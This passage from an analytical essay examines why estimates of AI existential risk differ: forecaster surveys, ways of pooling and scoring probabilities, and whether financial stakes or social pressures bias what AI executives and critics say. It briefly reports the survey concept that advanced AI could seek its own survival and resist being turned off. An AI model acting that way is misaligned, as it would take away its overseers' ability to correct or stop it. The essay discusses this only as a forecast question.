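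The disagreement rested on different assumptions about history. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what had happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans reached them. Each side had chosen a different reference class, and discussion could not show which was right.

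The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret this. One pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to offer a theory, while someone who predicts more of the same can cite the historical record. Another accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if one fails to convince a group of good forecasters, that is strong evidence against it. The strength of that evidence depends on whether people who are good at ordinary forecasts are also good at judging arguments about AI.

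### Two camps among AI experts

A split of this kind also exists among people who work on AI. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading AI conference. The 111 who responded rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

People who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn off a system that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others thought advanced systems would develop a drive to preserve themselves and would be hard to control. On whether we can always turn AI off, safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93. But many people didn't fit either group. Of all respondents, 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about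 them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

The least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety research. About 63% of all respondents had either never heard the term "instrumental convergence" or had heard it but knew no more about it. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and their own survival. The abstract's figure doesn't match this, since it has only 21% of respondents having heard of the concept. Field suggests that people communicating the risks should start by explaining such concepts.

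This may be too hopeful. People who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it, so their doubts may be the cause of their ignorance rather than the result. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and barely changed their estimates. The survey is also weak evidence about safety researchers, because it reached only about ten of them, mostly through a single fellowship programme. Those researchers were less familiar than their colleagues with some ordinary machine-learning concepts, so each group knew its own subject better.

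### What a factor of two hundred shows

A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann makes lasting disagreement seem surprising. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that if perfectly rational people start with the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities and rationality are common knowledge among them, they must end up with the same probability. The paper also says that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament, with rewards for sharing the best arguments, hadn't moved either side much. The theorem implies that at least one of its conditions failed, but not which one or which side was responsible.

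The gap is also less extreme than it sounds. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12% means odds of about 1 to 832. To move from the lower figure to the higher, a sceptic would need evidence about 208 times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. Eight independent clues, each twice as likely if doom is coming, would be more than enough, since 2 to the eighth power is 256. So small differences in how two people judge a handful of arguments can put their estimates hundreds of times apart, especially if one of them counts the same argument twice under different names.

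Such a gap gives outsiders a good reason not to rely on either group's number alone. It doesn't show that the truth lies in between, and it is no more comforting than alarming. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying were both "too damn high", so the policy response should be the same.

### Whether accurate forecasters agree about doom

If the people who were right about recent events also agreed on the probability of catastrophe, it might be reasonable to trust them over everyone else. The 2022 tournament allows a check because 38 of its 172 questions had known answers by 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. On those questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

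The experts did better on AI, though. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results of three tests of language models, and to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
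| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters had expected a gold medal in 2035 and the experts in 2030. All four results depended on how fast AI systems improved, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. Multiplying the ratios would suggest that the experts had given the actual outcomes about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters had, but that calculation is valid only if the results were independent.

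The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts' predictions were also further from the actual price of green hydrogen. Perhaps experts tend to expect rapid progress in their own fields, which happened to be right for AI.

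The Institute then compared forecasters' accuracy with their estimates of long-range risks, including AI. The correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate.

This is fairly weak evidence that no link exists. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or trends that continued, and individual forecasters did not beat a simple formula that predicted no change. Such a formula would also be right about human extinction every year until extinction happened. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

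### Why underrating AI progress is not the same as underrating the risk

Superforecasters were badly wrong about the olympiad, but that doesn't show they are wrong about catastrophe too. An AI gold medal is evidence mainly about how soon AI will become powerful, and an estimate of catastrophe also depends on what happens once it does.

The sceptics of 2023 gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. If they had become certain of it and changed nothing else, their 0.12% estimate would have risen only to about 0.13%. Faster progress would matter more if it convinced them that AI far beyond human ability will arrive this century. Suppose a sceptic gives that a 10% chance and thinks such AI would then have a 1.2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, which makes her overall estimate 0.12%. If she becomes certain that it will arrive, her estimate rises tenfold to 1.2%, still far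 below 20%. To reach 20%, she would also have to change her mind about what such a system would do or how well people would control it.

Faster progress could itself make AI more dangerous, as the Forecasting Research Institute's Wave 9 panel thought, but capable systems can also provide reassuring evidence. The concerned group said it would worry less if AI progressed for years without METR or anyone else finding the abilities the group feared.

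Still, the error counts somewhat against the superforecasters. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One explanation he considers is that AI's abilities all improve together, so the forecasters made a single mistake that was repeated across many questions. Another is that good forecasters usually start from past frequencies and adjust slightly, and this method works badly for AI. If the second explanation is right, a low p(doom) reached the same way deserves less trust.

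### Combining five estimates

Suppose five people who seem equally well qualified answer the same question with 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 30% and 90%. Someone who wants a single number could report any of the following:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean of the probabilities | 25% |
| Median | 5% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 7% |

The last method converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root. The result is about 0.073, which converts back to a probability of 0.073/1.073, or about 0.07.

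Taking the mean makes sense if you think one of the five is right and have no idea which. They needn't have formed their opinions independently, because the mean treats the opinions as alternatives rather than as cumulative evidence. But the person who said 90% contributes 18 of the mean's 25 percentage points, so anyone who uses it should have a good reason to give her a one in five chance of being right.

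The median doesn't depend on how extreme the outlying answers are. In the 2022 tournament, the participants' median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's. Medians work because overestimates offset underestimates, which happens most reliably when people make their mistakes independently. If three of the five got their opinions from the same essay, the median may reflect little more than that essay.

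The geometric mean of the odds is as sensitive to very low answers as to very high ones. If the least worried person said 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, the result would fall from 7% to under 2%, while the arithmetic mean would hardly change. A single answer of zero would make the result zero. The method works well for combining estimates from people who have seen much the same evidence but interpret it differently, because it averages the strength of their conclusions.

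If the forecasters had independent evidence, averaging their estimates would be too cautious. For example, two doctors might both start at 50% that a patient has a disease, and each reach 80% after a separate, independent test. Each test multiplied the odds by 4, so together they give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%.

To apply the doctors' rule to the five estimates, we need to know the probability they all started from, before any evidence was considered. If it was 1%, the combined probability is more than 99%, because most of the estimates must then reflect evidence for doom. The combined probability is 21% if they started from 5%, and about two in a million if they started from 50%. Nobody knows the right starting point, and people who state a p(doom) tend to read one another's work, so treating their opinions as independent would be unwise.

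A combined estimate also depends on who is invited. The 22 final estimates from the adversarial collaboration have a mean of about 12% and a median of 2.2%. The median is halfway between the estimates of the most worried sceptic and the least worried member of the other group, so recruiting a few more people from either group could have moved it a long way without anyone changing their mind.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody can wait for

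An ordinary scoring rule rewards forecasters only once the outcome is known, so it is no use for forecasts of extinction by 2100. One alternative is to score forecasters on earlier events. *Improving judgments of existential risk* argues that this helps only if those events are precursors of the catastrophe, and that tournaments should also reward people for spotting early warning signs and explaining them well.

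Reciprocal scoring does not require waiting for any event. The organisers split forecasters into two groups and pay each person according to how close her forecast is to the other group's median. If she thinks the others are skilled and trying to find the truth, her best guess at the truth should also be a good guess at their answer.

This is a problem when she knows something they don't. Suppose she has found a strong argument for 10%, but expects the other group's median to be 0.4%. She will probably earn most by writing 0.4%. If everyone does this, the scheme rewards people for repeating the conventional answer, and nobody hears her argument. People already watch their peers closely. In the 2023 collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a change of mind among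 trusted peers would suggest that new evidence had appeared, though some people may just defer to their friends.

Another method, the Bayesian truth serum, rewards people for answers that are more common than the group predicted. Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed it in 2004. Each person answers the question and predicts how everyone else will answer. Suppose people typically predict that 15% of researchers will put the risk above 10%, but 30% do. Those researchers score log(0.30/0.15), or about 0.69, and everyone else scores log(0.70/0.85), or about −0.19. A separate part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

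This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who privately puts the risk above 10% will expect that answer to be more common than the rest of the group predicts, so she expects to score better by admitting it. The method therefore protects unpopular opinions better than reciprocal scoring does. But the proof that honesty is the best strategy assumes that the group is large, that its members share the same prior, and that everyone else answers honestly. Different priors may be what separates the sceptics from the concerned. The method also doesn't reward accuracy, so a community that sincerely shares a false belief can score as well as one that is right. A faction could also raise its scores by agreeing to give the same answer regardless of what its members think, since that would make the answer surprisingly common.

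Conditional trees connect distant catastrophes to earlier events that people can check. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters and produced 75 questions whose answers would be informative about AI risk. A forecaster gives a probability for each early event, and says what her p(doom) would be if it happened and if it didn't. In an example from the adversarial collaboration, someone with a p(doom) of 25% considers an event with a 20% chance. Her p(doom) would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. These numbers are consistent with her current p(doom), because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% is 25%.

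Once the event has happened or failed to happen, others can score her 20% and see whether she changed her mind as she said she would. But they still can't check the 6.2% or the 29.7%. If experts choose the questions, the tree will also tend to contain only the routes to disaster they already take seriously. Someone who shares the field's assumptions may then score well on every early event, even if the danger comes from something nobody put in the tree.

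The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, the project involving Philip Tetlock, has AI systems forecast a range of disasters. Harford says these run from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of a tenth of humanity. Smaller disasters happen often enough for people to check the forecasts, and they may reveal something about larger ones. (Bonds that pay out on smaller disasters would rely on the same idea.)

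In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander describes asking an AI forecasting system whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. It sent out three subagents and had read 16 websites within two minutes. After five minutes it gave a 7% chance, citing the number of different cold viruses and the difficulty of getting people to use preventive treatments.

The Outlook's AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 at under 0.5%, and the chance of a catastrophe on that scale from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%. Their figures for AI, including the "under 5% by 2050" mentioned earlier, are consistent with the medians of the human experts in Wave 9.

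That agreement may not mean much. The AI systems can read the human experts' forecasts online, and if they rely on those forecasts, their answers add little new evidence. Running one model a hundred times doesn't create a hundred independent forecasters either. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that about a year earlier they did much worse on conditional questions. Asking them to assume that AI will advance quickly doesn't help, because they raise all their AI-related estimates without properly working out what would follow.

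Choosing AI forecasters by their short-range scores could also favour those that stay close to past frequencies. That habit is sensible for predicting accidents that kill a thousand people, because there are past cases to learn from. There are no past cases of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and a forecaster that always answered "almost certainly not" would have a perfect record until one happened.

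## Whether financial interests bias the stated numbers

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. At the offer price, Dario Amodei and his six co-founders owned stakes worth nearly $150 billion in total, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). That averages about $21 billion each, so a 1% rise in the share price would make the average co-founder about $210 million richer. Many people suspect that money on this scale affects what Amodei says about the danger of AI. Even before the share offering, in June 2025, eWeek reported the theory that executives' visions of doom were "grim marketing".

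Spelled out as an argument, it goes like this:

1. The speaker gains if people believe his number.
2. The gain affects what he says or what he thinks.
3. The effect is to raise the number, and by a lot.
4. So listeners should treat the number as too high.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. The same argument, with "raise" changed to "lower" and "high" to "low", applies to people who sell AI chips and say there is no risk.

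### Whether warnings sell AI

Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their own work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, makes a milder claim in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He thinks the warnings help to sell AI, whether or not anyone intends them to, because a technology that could wipe out civilisation also sounds capable of handling work emails.

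Some people in finance agree that the warnings don't harm the companies. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, explains that if AI is dangerous enough, companies and governments will have to buy more of it to defend themselves. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence told her that a company promoting a share offering wants this much attention. But an S&P analyst said the end of civilisation doesn't come up in meetings with investors, and the investor Paul Kedrosky said some people feared that talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in the companies at shareholders' expense. These are a few people's opinions, and Anthropic had no public share price at the time. Now that it has one, researchers could check how it moves when an executive states a probability.

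The theory explains why a company would call its product powerful, but not why it would admit that it may not be able to control that product. A manager who buys an AI agent to answer emails wants it to follow instructions. Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence would be an odd sales pitch. Yann LeCun, who thinks the warnings are wrong, calls them the worst marketing campaign imaginable for the industry, as quoted in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026).

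TechCrunch journalists had a similar disagreement, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed in *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026). Kirsten Korosec thought many of the warnings were sincere but also showed off what the models could do, and that investors might value a company more highly because its models seemed dangerous. Sean O'Kane replied that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face looked to him like the work of companies that hadn't fully mastered their own models, not like polished publicity.

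If warnings of catastrophe attracted investors, we would expect to find many of them in Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes the company to potential shareholders. It does warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that the prospectus describes this as a concern even within the company. Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus, according to a chart in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

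The length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing proves little. Most of the risks are ordinary ones, such as losing key staff. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Listing a risk also helps protect a company from lawsuits by shareholders who later lose money.

The blogger thezvi makes the opposite complaint in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He found only brief mentions of existential risk in the filing, and thought Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company and "downplaying the danger quite a lot". If he is right, this counts against the sales theory. Lawyers usually want more warnings in a prospectus, so the company presumably expected investors to dislike the subject.

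But Anthropic does sell itself as the careful company. Its founders told shareholders in a letter that they started it largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* notes that the company presents even its share offering as a step towards reducing the risk.

For a company like this, the most profitable p(doom) to state is probably somewhere in the middle, because 0.1% would make its caution look unnecessary and 90% would make people ask why it was building AI at all. If Amodei privately believed the risk was 5%, his interests might push his public number up, but if he believed it was 60%, they would push it down. The third premise therefore depends on already knowing roughly what he thinks. Jacob Coxon's claim that executives tone down in the press what they say in private suggests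 that their interests push their public numbers down.

### Whether warnings bring helpful laws

Regulatory capture happens when the companies that a law is supposed to restrain manage to shape it for their own benefit. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". LeCun says he worries more about regulatory capture than about extinction.

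Amodei replied to Sacks within days. He pointed out that SB 53, a California safety law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

Outsiders can check his first point against what the company proposes. In June 2026, Anthropic published a policy framework that would cover only models capable of catastrophic harm, with revenue and spending thresholds that only very large developers would meet (Anthropic, 2026). The rules would apply to Anthropic but not to a small start-up. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the accusation, that the company wants to crush newcomers. But the rules could still hurt a large rival that had spent less on safety testing, or discourage a growing company from crossing the thresholds.

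Anthropic's critics on the safety side accuse it of nearly the opposite. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that the company pretended to support oversight while opposing strict measures, including independent agencies and enforcement before any harm occurs. It also accuses Jack Clark, a co-founder, of falsely claiming that New York's RAISE Act would hurt small companies. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, warns more generally against letting the people who build AI decide how to govern it.

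Both sets of critics could be partly right, because a company might want regulation only if it is weak. But a high p(doom) is a poor way to argue for weak regulation, because it makes strict laws and even bans look reasonable. The leading companies also disagree about what they want. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political fund that fights state AI laws. If warnings reliably led to profitable laws, the companies would probably agree more.

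A speaker's motive may not matter much for some decisions. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a letter from the British politician Darren Jones, who wrote that people's views ranged from fear of "the end of humanity" to suspicion of "marketing hype". "Either way," he concluded, "governments must now step in."

### The calls to slow down

On 1 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the American regulator. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that within two weeks both companies had called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares. In July employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including some co-founders, signed an open letter asking the American government to coordinate a slowdown. In September Amodei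 argued for a slowdown again in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed.

thezvi reports that Anthropic will not slow down alone and tells investors that it would lose to competitors if it didn't use AI to speed up its own research. This looks like hypocrisy to someone already suspicious, but it also fits Coxon's account of companies that carry on only because their rivals do. A company would say this whether it sincerely feared a race or wanted credit for offering to stop without having to do it.

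Judge proposes a more specific motive in *Las advertencias interesadas de las empresas de IA*. OpenAI and Anthropic need shareholders to believe in a huge market and lenders to believe that spending will come under control. An existential risk, he argues, gives them a respectable reason to spend less. But Anthropic has already committed to much of the spending. The *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by thezvi, reported that the company owes around $450 billion under cloud-computing agreements over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of them. A slowdown would therefore save it less than Judge's theory seems to require.

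A simpler suspicion is that a slowdown helps the leading company, since rivals can't overtake it if everyone has to stop. This would apply to Anthropic only while it led, and an agreement strict enough to be effective would also slow its own growth.

Warnings can also hurt the company that makes them. An injured person's lawyer could quote an executive's stated 25% as evidence that he had foreseen the danger. According to the prospectus, no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident, and an accident at any AI company could provoke sweeping regulation that would damage Anthropic's business. Anthropic's reputation for caution hasn't helped it with the present American government either. In February, after Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, President Trump told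 federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. The dispute wasn't about extinction, so it isn't direct evidence that stating a high p(doom) hurts a company, but it does show that taking a position on safety sometimes hurts Anthropic.

### The interests behind low numbers

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips power most large AI models. In September 2026 he said there was a "0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world. He said people who claim otherwise "must be doing it for ulterior reasons," and suggested politics or a wish for attention (interview quoted by Tom's Hardware in *Jensen Huang says there is '0% chance' AI destroys the world*). Hong (2026), in *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*, took him to mean that AI pioneers might have their own motives for wanting a slowdown.

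Huang's own motive is at least as easy to see. Demand for AI chips had made Nvidia the world's most valuable company, worth $5.3 trillion, and a slowdown would presumably reduce that demand. He also wants the US government to let Nvidia sell more of its chips in China. When an interviewer asked why Americans should trust him, given these incentives, he replied that Nvidia's success depended on the safe deployment of products, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*.

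That is a reason for him to want safe products, but Amodei has the same reason and gives a very different number. An accident in 2027 would hurt both their companies. That incentive doesn't by itself make either of them a reliable judge of whether AI will kill everyone in 2036, when today's shareholders may have sold their shares and, if the pessimists are right, no one will be left to hold the companies liable.

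Huang's annoyance is some evidence against the sales theory. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies and took part in a private sale of Anthropic shares alongside the public offering, so it would also profit if talk of extinction sold more AI. Huang evidently thinks the talk hurts business, or that it may lead to laws that would hurt it.

Huang and Amodei had already quarrelled in 2025. In June, Huang told reporters in Paris that Amodei considered AI so scary that only Anthropic should build it. In July, Amodei called this an "outrageous lie" and said he had never said anything like it. He wanted a "race to the top", in which companies copied one another's safety practices.

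LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about the extinction of humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He too has a company, AMI Labs, which develops "world models" that learn how the physical world behaves. He expects them to replace the language models that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. He benefits if investors believe that language models are a dead end, and that belief also implies that these models are unlikely to kill anyone. Strict laws could also burden a young company like his.

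The table lists what different groups could gain from each kind of number. It shows only possible motives, and someone can have a motive without acting on it.

| Group | Possible gain from high numbers | Possible gain from low numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of AI companies | A reputation for powerful products and for care; laws that suit them | Fewer restrictions, less liability, calmer investors |
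| Employees with shares | More money and staff for safety teams | A higher share price, if alarm puts investors off; an easier conscience |
| Chip sellers | Sales of AI for defence against AI | No slowdown; fewer export bans |
| Investors | Publicity for the companies they own | Faster growth; no government stake |
| Developers of open models | Very little | Freedom to release models that they can't recall |
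| Campaign groups | Donations and volunteers | Industry funding, for groups that oppose regulation |
| Academics | Grants for safety research | Attention for their work on AI's present harms |
| Commentators | Readers who are afraid | Readers who are tired of being afraid |

Campaigners and academics have much less money at stake than the founders, but their work may depend on a particular answer about the risk. If everyone decided that the risk was negligible, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would lose most of its reason to exist. Yoshua Bengio leads LawZero, a non-profit that raised about $30 million from donors in 2025 to develop safer AI. On the other side, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a book called *AI Snake Oil* and would be embarrassed if the boldest claims about AI turned out to be true. These interests alone don't justify dismissing any of these people, but anyone who discounts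 Amodei because of his shares should also consider what Bengio's donors and Narayanan's readers want to hear.

### Lying, motivated reasoning and selection

A speaker's opinions may match his financial interests for three reasons. He may be lying, stating a number he doesn't believe. He may be engaging in motivated reasoning, examining welcome arguments less strictly than unwelcome ones and so sincerely coming to believe what suits him. Or the match may come from selection, meaning that he held the opinion first and then took a job that suited it, so the money didn't change his opinion.

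People who lie in public say something different in private. In 2002 New York's attorney general published emails in which analysts at the bank Merrill Lynch privately disparaged shares they were recommending to the public. If AI companies were inventing their fears, one would expect similar leaks by now, showing that employees don't share those fears. Former employees have many complaints about the companies, but in the best-known recent account, Coxon's, people sound more frightened in private. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks the warnings are unscientific, but that is different from accusing her old colleagues of not believing them. A conspiracy to exaggerate therefore seems unlikely. It is harder to rule out that a few executives exaggerate, or that many understate.

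Reading the executives' essays also doesn't settle whether financial interests bias their numbers. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejects the idea that Amodei is protecting his market position and thinks he feels obliged to describe what he expects. Quartz found that his January 2026 essay also read as "a positioning statement". Both judge his sincerity from his prose, but an insincere writer could have written the same thing.

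Motivated reasoning is harder to detect, because the speaker sincerely believes the number. It could also push the number up or down. An engineer may not want to believe that her work could kill her children, so she might settle for a lower number than the evidence supports. Amodei makes a similar point about the whole industry in his essay. He calls the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap", because so much potential profit makes it hard for people to restrain AI. But Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, told CNN, in the report that Scripps News carried, that there is something "very seductive" about making a machine spring to life. He thinks people who have felt this easily come to believe that progress has no limits and could lead even to catastrophe.

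Selection can make a company's staff look biased even if money has never changed anyone's mind. In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers, 55 think the risk is 1%, 30 think it is 15%, and 15 think it is 60%. A company that calls itself careful offers all of them jobs. Most of the first group decline because they think the company's safety concerns are silly, and most of the last group decline because they think the work is too dangerous. The company hires 11 people who say 1%, 20 who say 15%, and two who say 60%. The median estimate is 15% among its staff but 1% among all 100 researchers. An outsider who compared the two medians might conclude that the company's money had raised its staff's estimates fifteenfold.

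Amodei and LeCun, for example, each founded a company that fitted what he already thought. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known paper on how AI systems can go wrong, in 2016, about five years before he co-founded Anthropic. LeCun put the risk below 0.01% in 2024, while he was still at Meta, so his shares in AMI Labs can't have caused that opinion. Their earlier employers might have influenced them, though, and owning a company may make it harder for either to change his mind.

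If selection explains most of the pattern, a person's estimate deserves as much trust as it did before they took the job, but the estimates become misleading as a group. A journalist who interviews only people at AI companies will hear few estimates near zero or 100%, whatever the world's best-informed people think.

One rough way to separate the effect of money from selection is to follow one person as his stake grows. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion in May 2023 and $183 billion in September 2025. Over roughly the same period, Amodei's fortune multiplied, while his p(doom) went from "maybe 10% or 20%" to 25%, a small rise if it rose at all. This suggests his estimate doesn't closely follow his wealth. But his stake in 2023 was already large enough to influence an ordinary person, and his estimate might have fallen without it.

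Amodei's personal gain may also be smaller than the share price suggests. He wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's co-founders had all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He could still care a great deal about what that money would do, and people distort the truth for good causes as well as for personal gain.

### Bias where someone can check the answer

Other fields have better evidence because researchers there can compare what people with a financial stake said against what happened, or against what people without a stake said about the same thing.

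When a bank helps a company sell its shares for the first time, the bank's own analysts often then advise the public on whether to buy them. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) studied American share offerings from 1990 and 1991. Shortly after the offerings, analysts at the lead banks issued 50% more "buy" recommendations than analysts elsewhere. The shares they recommended also did worse than those recommended by unaffiliated analysts.

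In the same field, McNichols and O'Brien (1997), in *Self-Selection and Analyst Coverage*, found that analysts tend to start covering companies they like and drop those they don't. This selection makes published recommendations too optimistic on average, even if every analyst who publishes one is honest.

Drug trials show a similar pattern. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined studies that compared trials paid for by drug and device manufacturers with other trials. The manufacturers' trials had favourable results 27% more often and favourable conclusions 34% more often, yet by the usual measures their methods were no worse. A company can get a good result honestly, for instance by testing its drug against a weak competitor.

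A company with a financial interest can also leave its failures unreported. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials*, compared the medical journals with the complete records that manufacturers had to send to the American drug regulator. The regulator judged about half of the 74 trials positive, but 94% of the trials in the journals appeared positive. On average, the drugs looked 32% more effective in the journals than in the full records.

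None of these comparisons cleanly isolates motivated reasoning, because banks choose their clients and companies choose which drugs to test. An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning interests at random. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave students the documents from a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Students took one side or the other and earned a bonus for correctly predicting what a judge would award. Those on the motorcyclist's side predicted about $18,600 more than those on the driver's side. When students learned their side only after reading the documents, the gap shrank to about $6,900.

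Nobody had chosen a side, so selection can't explain the result, and the bonus gave everyone a reason to be honest. Most of the bias seems to have arisen while they were reading. If the same is true of AI, it matters when someone acquired a financial interest. A researcher who studied the arguments for years before joining a company may be less biased than one who first read them as an employee.

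These findings make the second premise believable, since even small interests can change what people sincerely think, and a $21 billion stake is a large one. They give much less support to the third premise. A bank clearly wants its client's shares to rise, and a manufacturer clearly wants its drug to work, but it isn't clear which p(doom) a company would like people to believe.

The sizes of these biases don't carry over easily to AI forecasts either. Manufacturers' trials are 27% more likely to favour the drug, but that doesn't mean a 25% risk should be cut to 20%, because the 27% compares how often trials reach a favourable verdict, not how strongly anyone believes something. No effect in these studies is comparable to the gap between the two groups in the 2023 adversarial collaboration. Biases could still be larger in AI than on Wall Street, because the outcomes for shares and drugs eventually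 expose wild exaggeration, while a p(doom) faces no such check.

### Attention and belonging

Most participants in that collaboration had no significant shareholdings, yet their probabilities still differed by more than a factor of a hundred. Something other than money must explain most of that gap. Honest differences in judgement are an obvious possible explanation, but people also have social reasons to prefer one number to another.

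A forecaster can gain attention or a reputation from a forecast even if it is wrong. Harford gives the example of Roger Babson, an early twentieth-century economic forecaster who tried to apply Newton's physics to the economy. It didn't work especially well, but he advertised his successes heavily. Someone who predicts human extinction can't advertise a correct forecast afterward, so any reward has to come beforehand, through interviews and book sales. Someone who predicts survival can claim to have been right each year that humanity survives.

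At a lecture in Paris in September 2026, described in Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), LeCun said that people who warn of catastrophe do so partly to wrap themselves in ethics, and spoke of "an enormous superiority complex". He also brought up Anthropic's funding from Open Philanthropy, which has links to effective altruism. He may be right to suspect some of these people of vanity, but the same charge could easily be made against LeCun, a famous scientist who calls his opponents deluded.

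Belonging to a group probably influences people's stated probabilities more than vanity does. A newcomer may seem uninformed if she says 0.1% among friends who mostly say 20%, or seem to belong to a cult if she says 20% at a company where people think of doom as one. Even if she is honest, her estimate may move toward her friends' because she hears their arguments more often and in better versions than their opponents'. This may have influenced some of the experts in the 2022 tournament, many of whom had attended effective altruism meetups.

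### Estimates by employer

The most direct test would compare how people with different employers answer the same question. The available data are too limited for this. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its 2026 survey doesn't separate the experts who work for AI companies from those who don't. AI Impacts' latest survey probably reached too few people at the leading companies, and Field's reached too few safety researchers. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute surveyed people who worked on long-term risks from AI and let them say where they worked. Only 44 replied, and all of them had already chosen to work on these risks.

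Samuel Marks has remarked that senior employees tend to worry more than junior ones. Financial interest could explain this, because senior staff usually own more shares. It could also be because they know more, or because many of them joined when AI safety was an obscure subject that attracted mainly people who were already worried.

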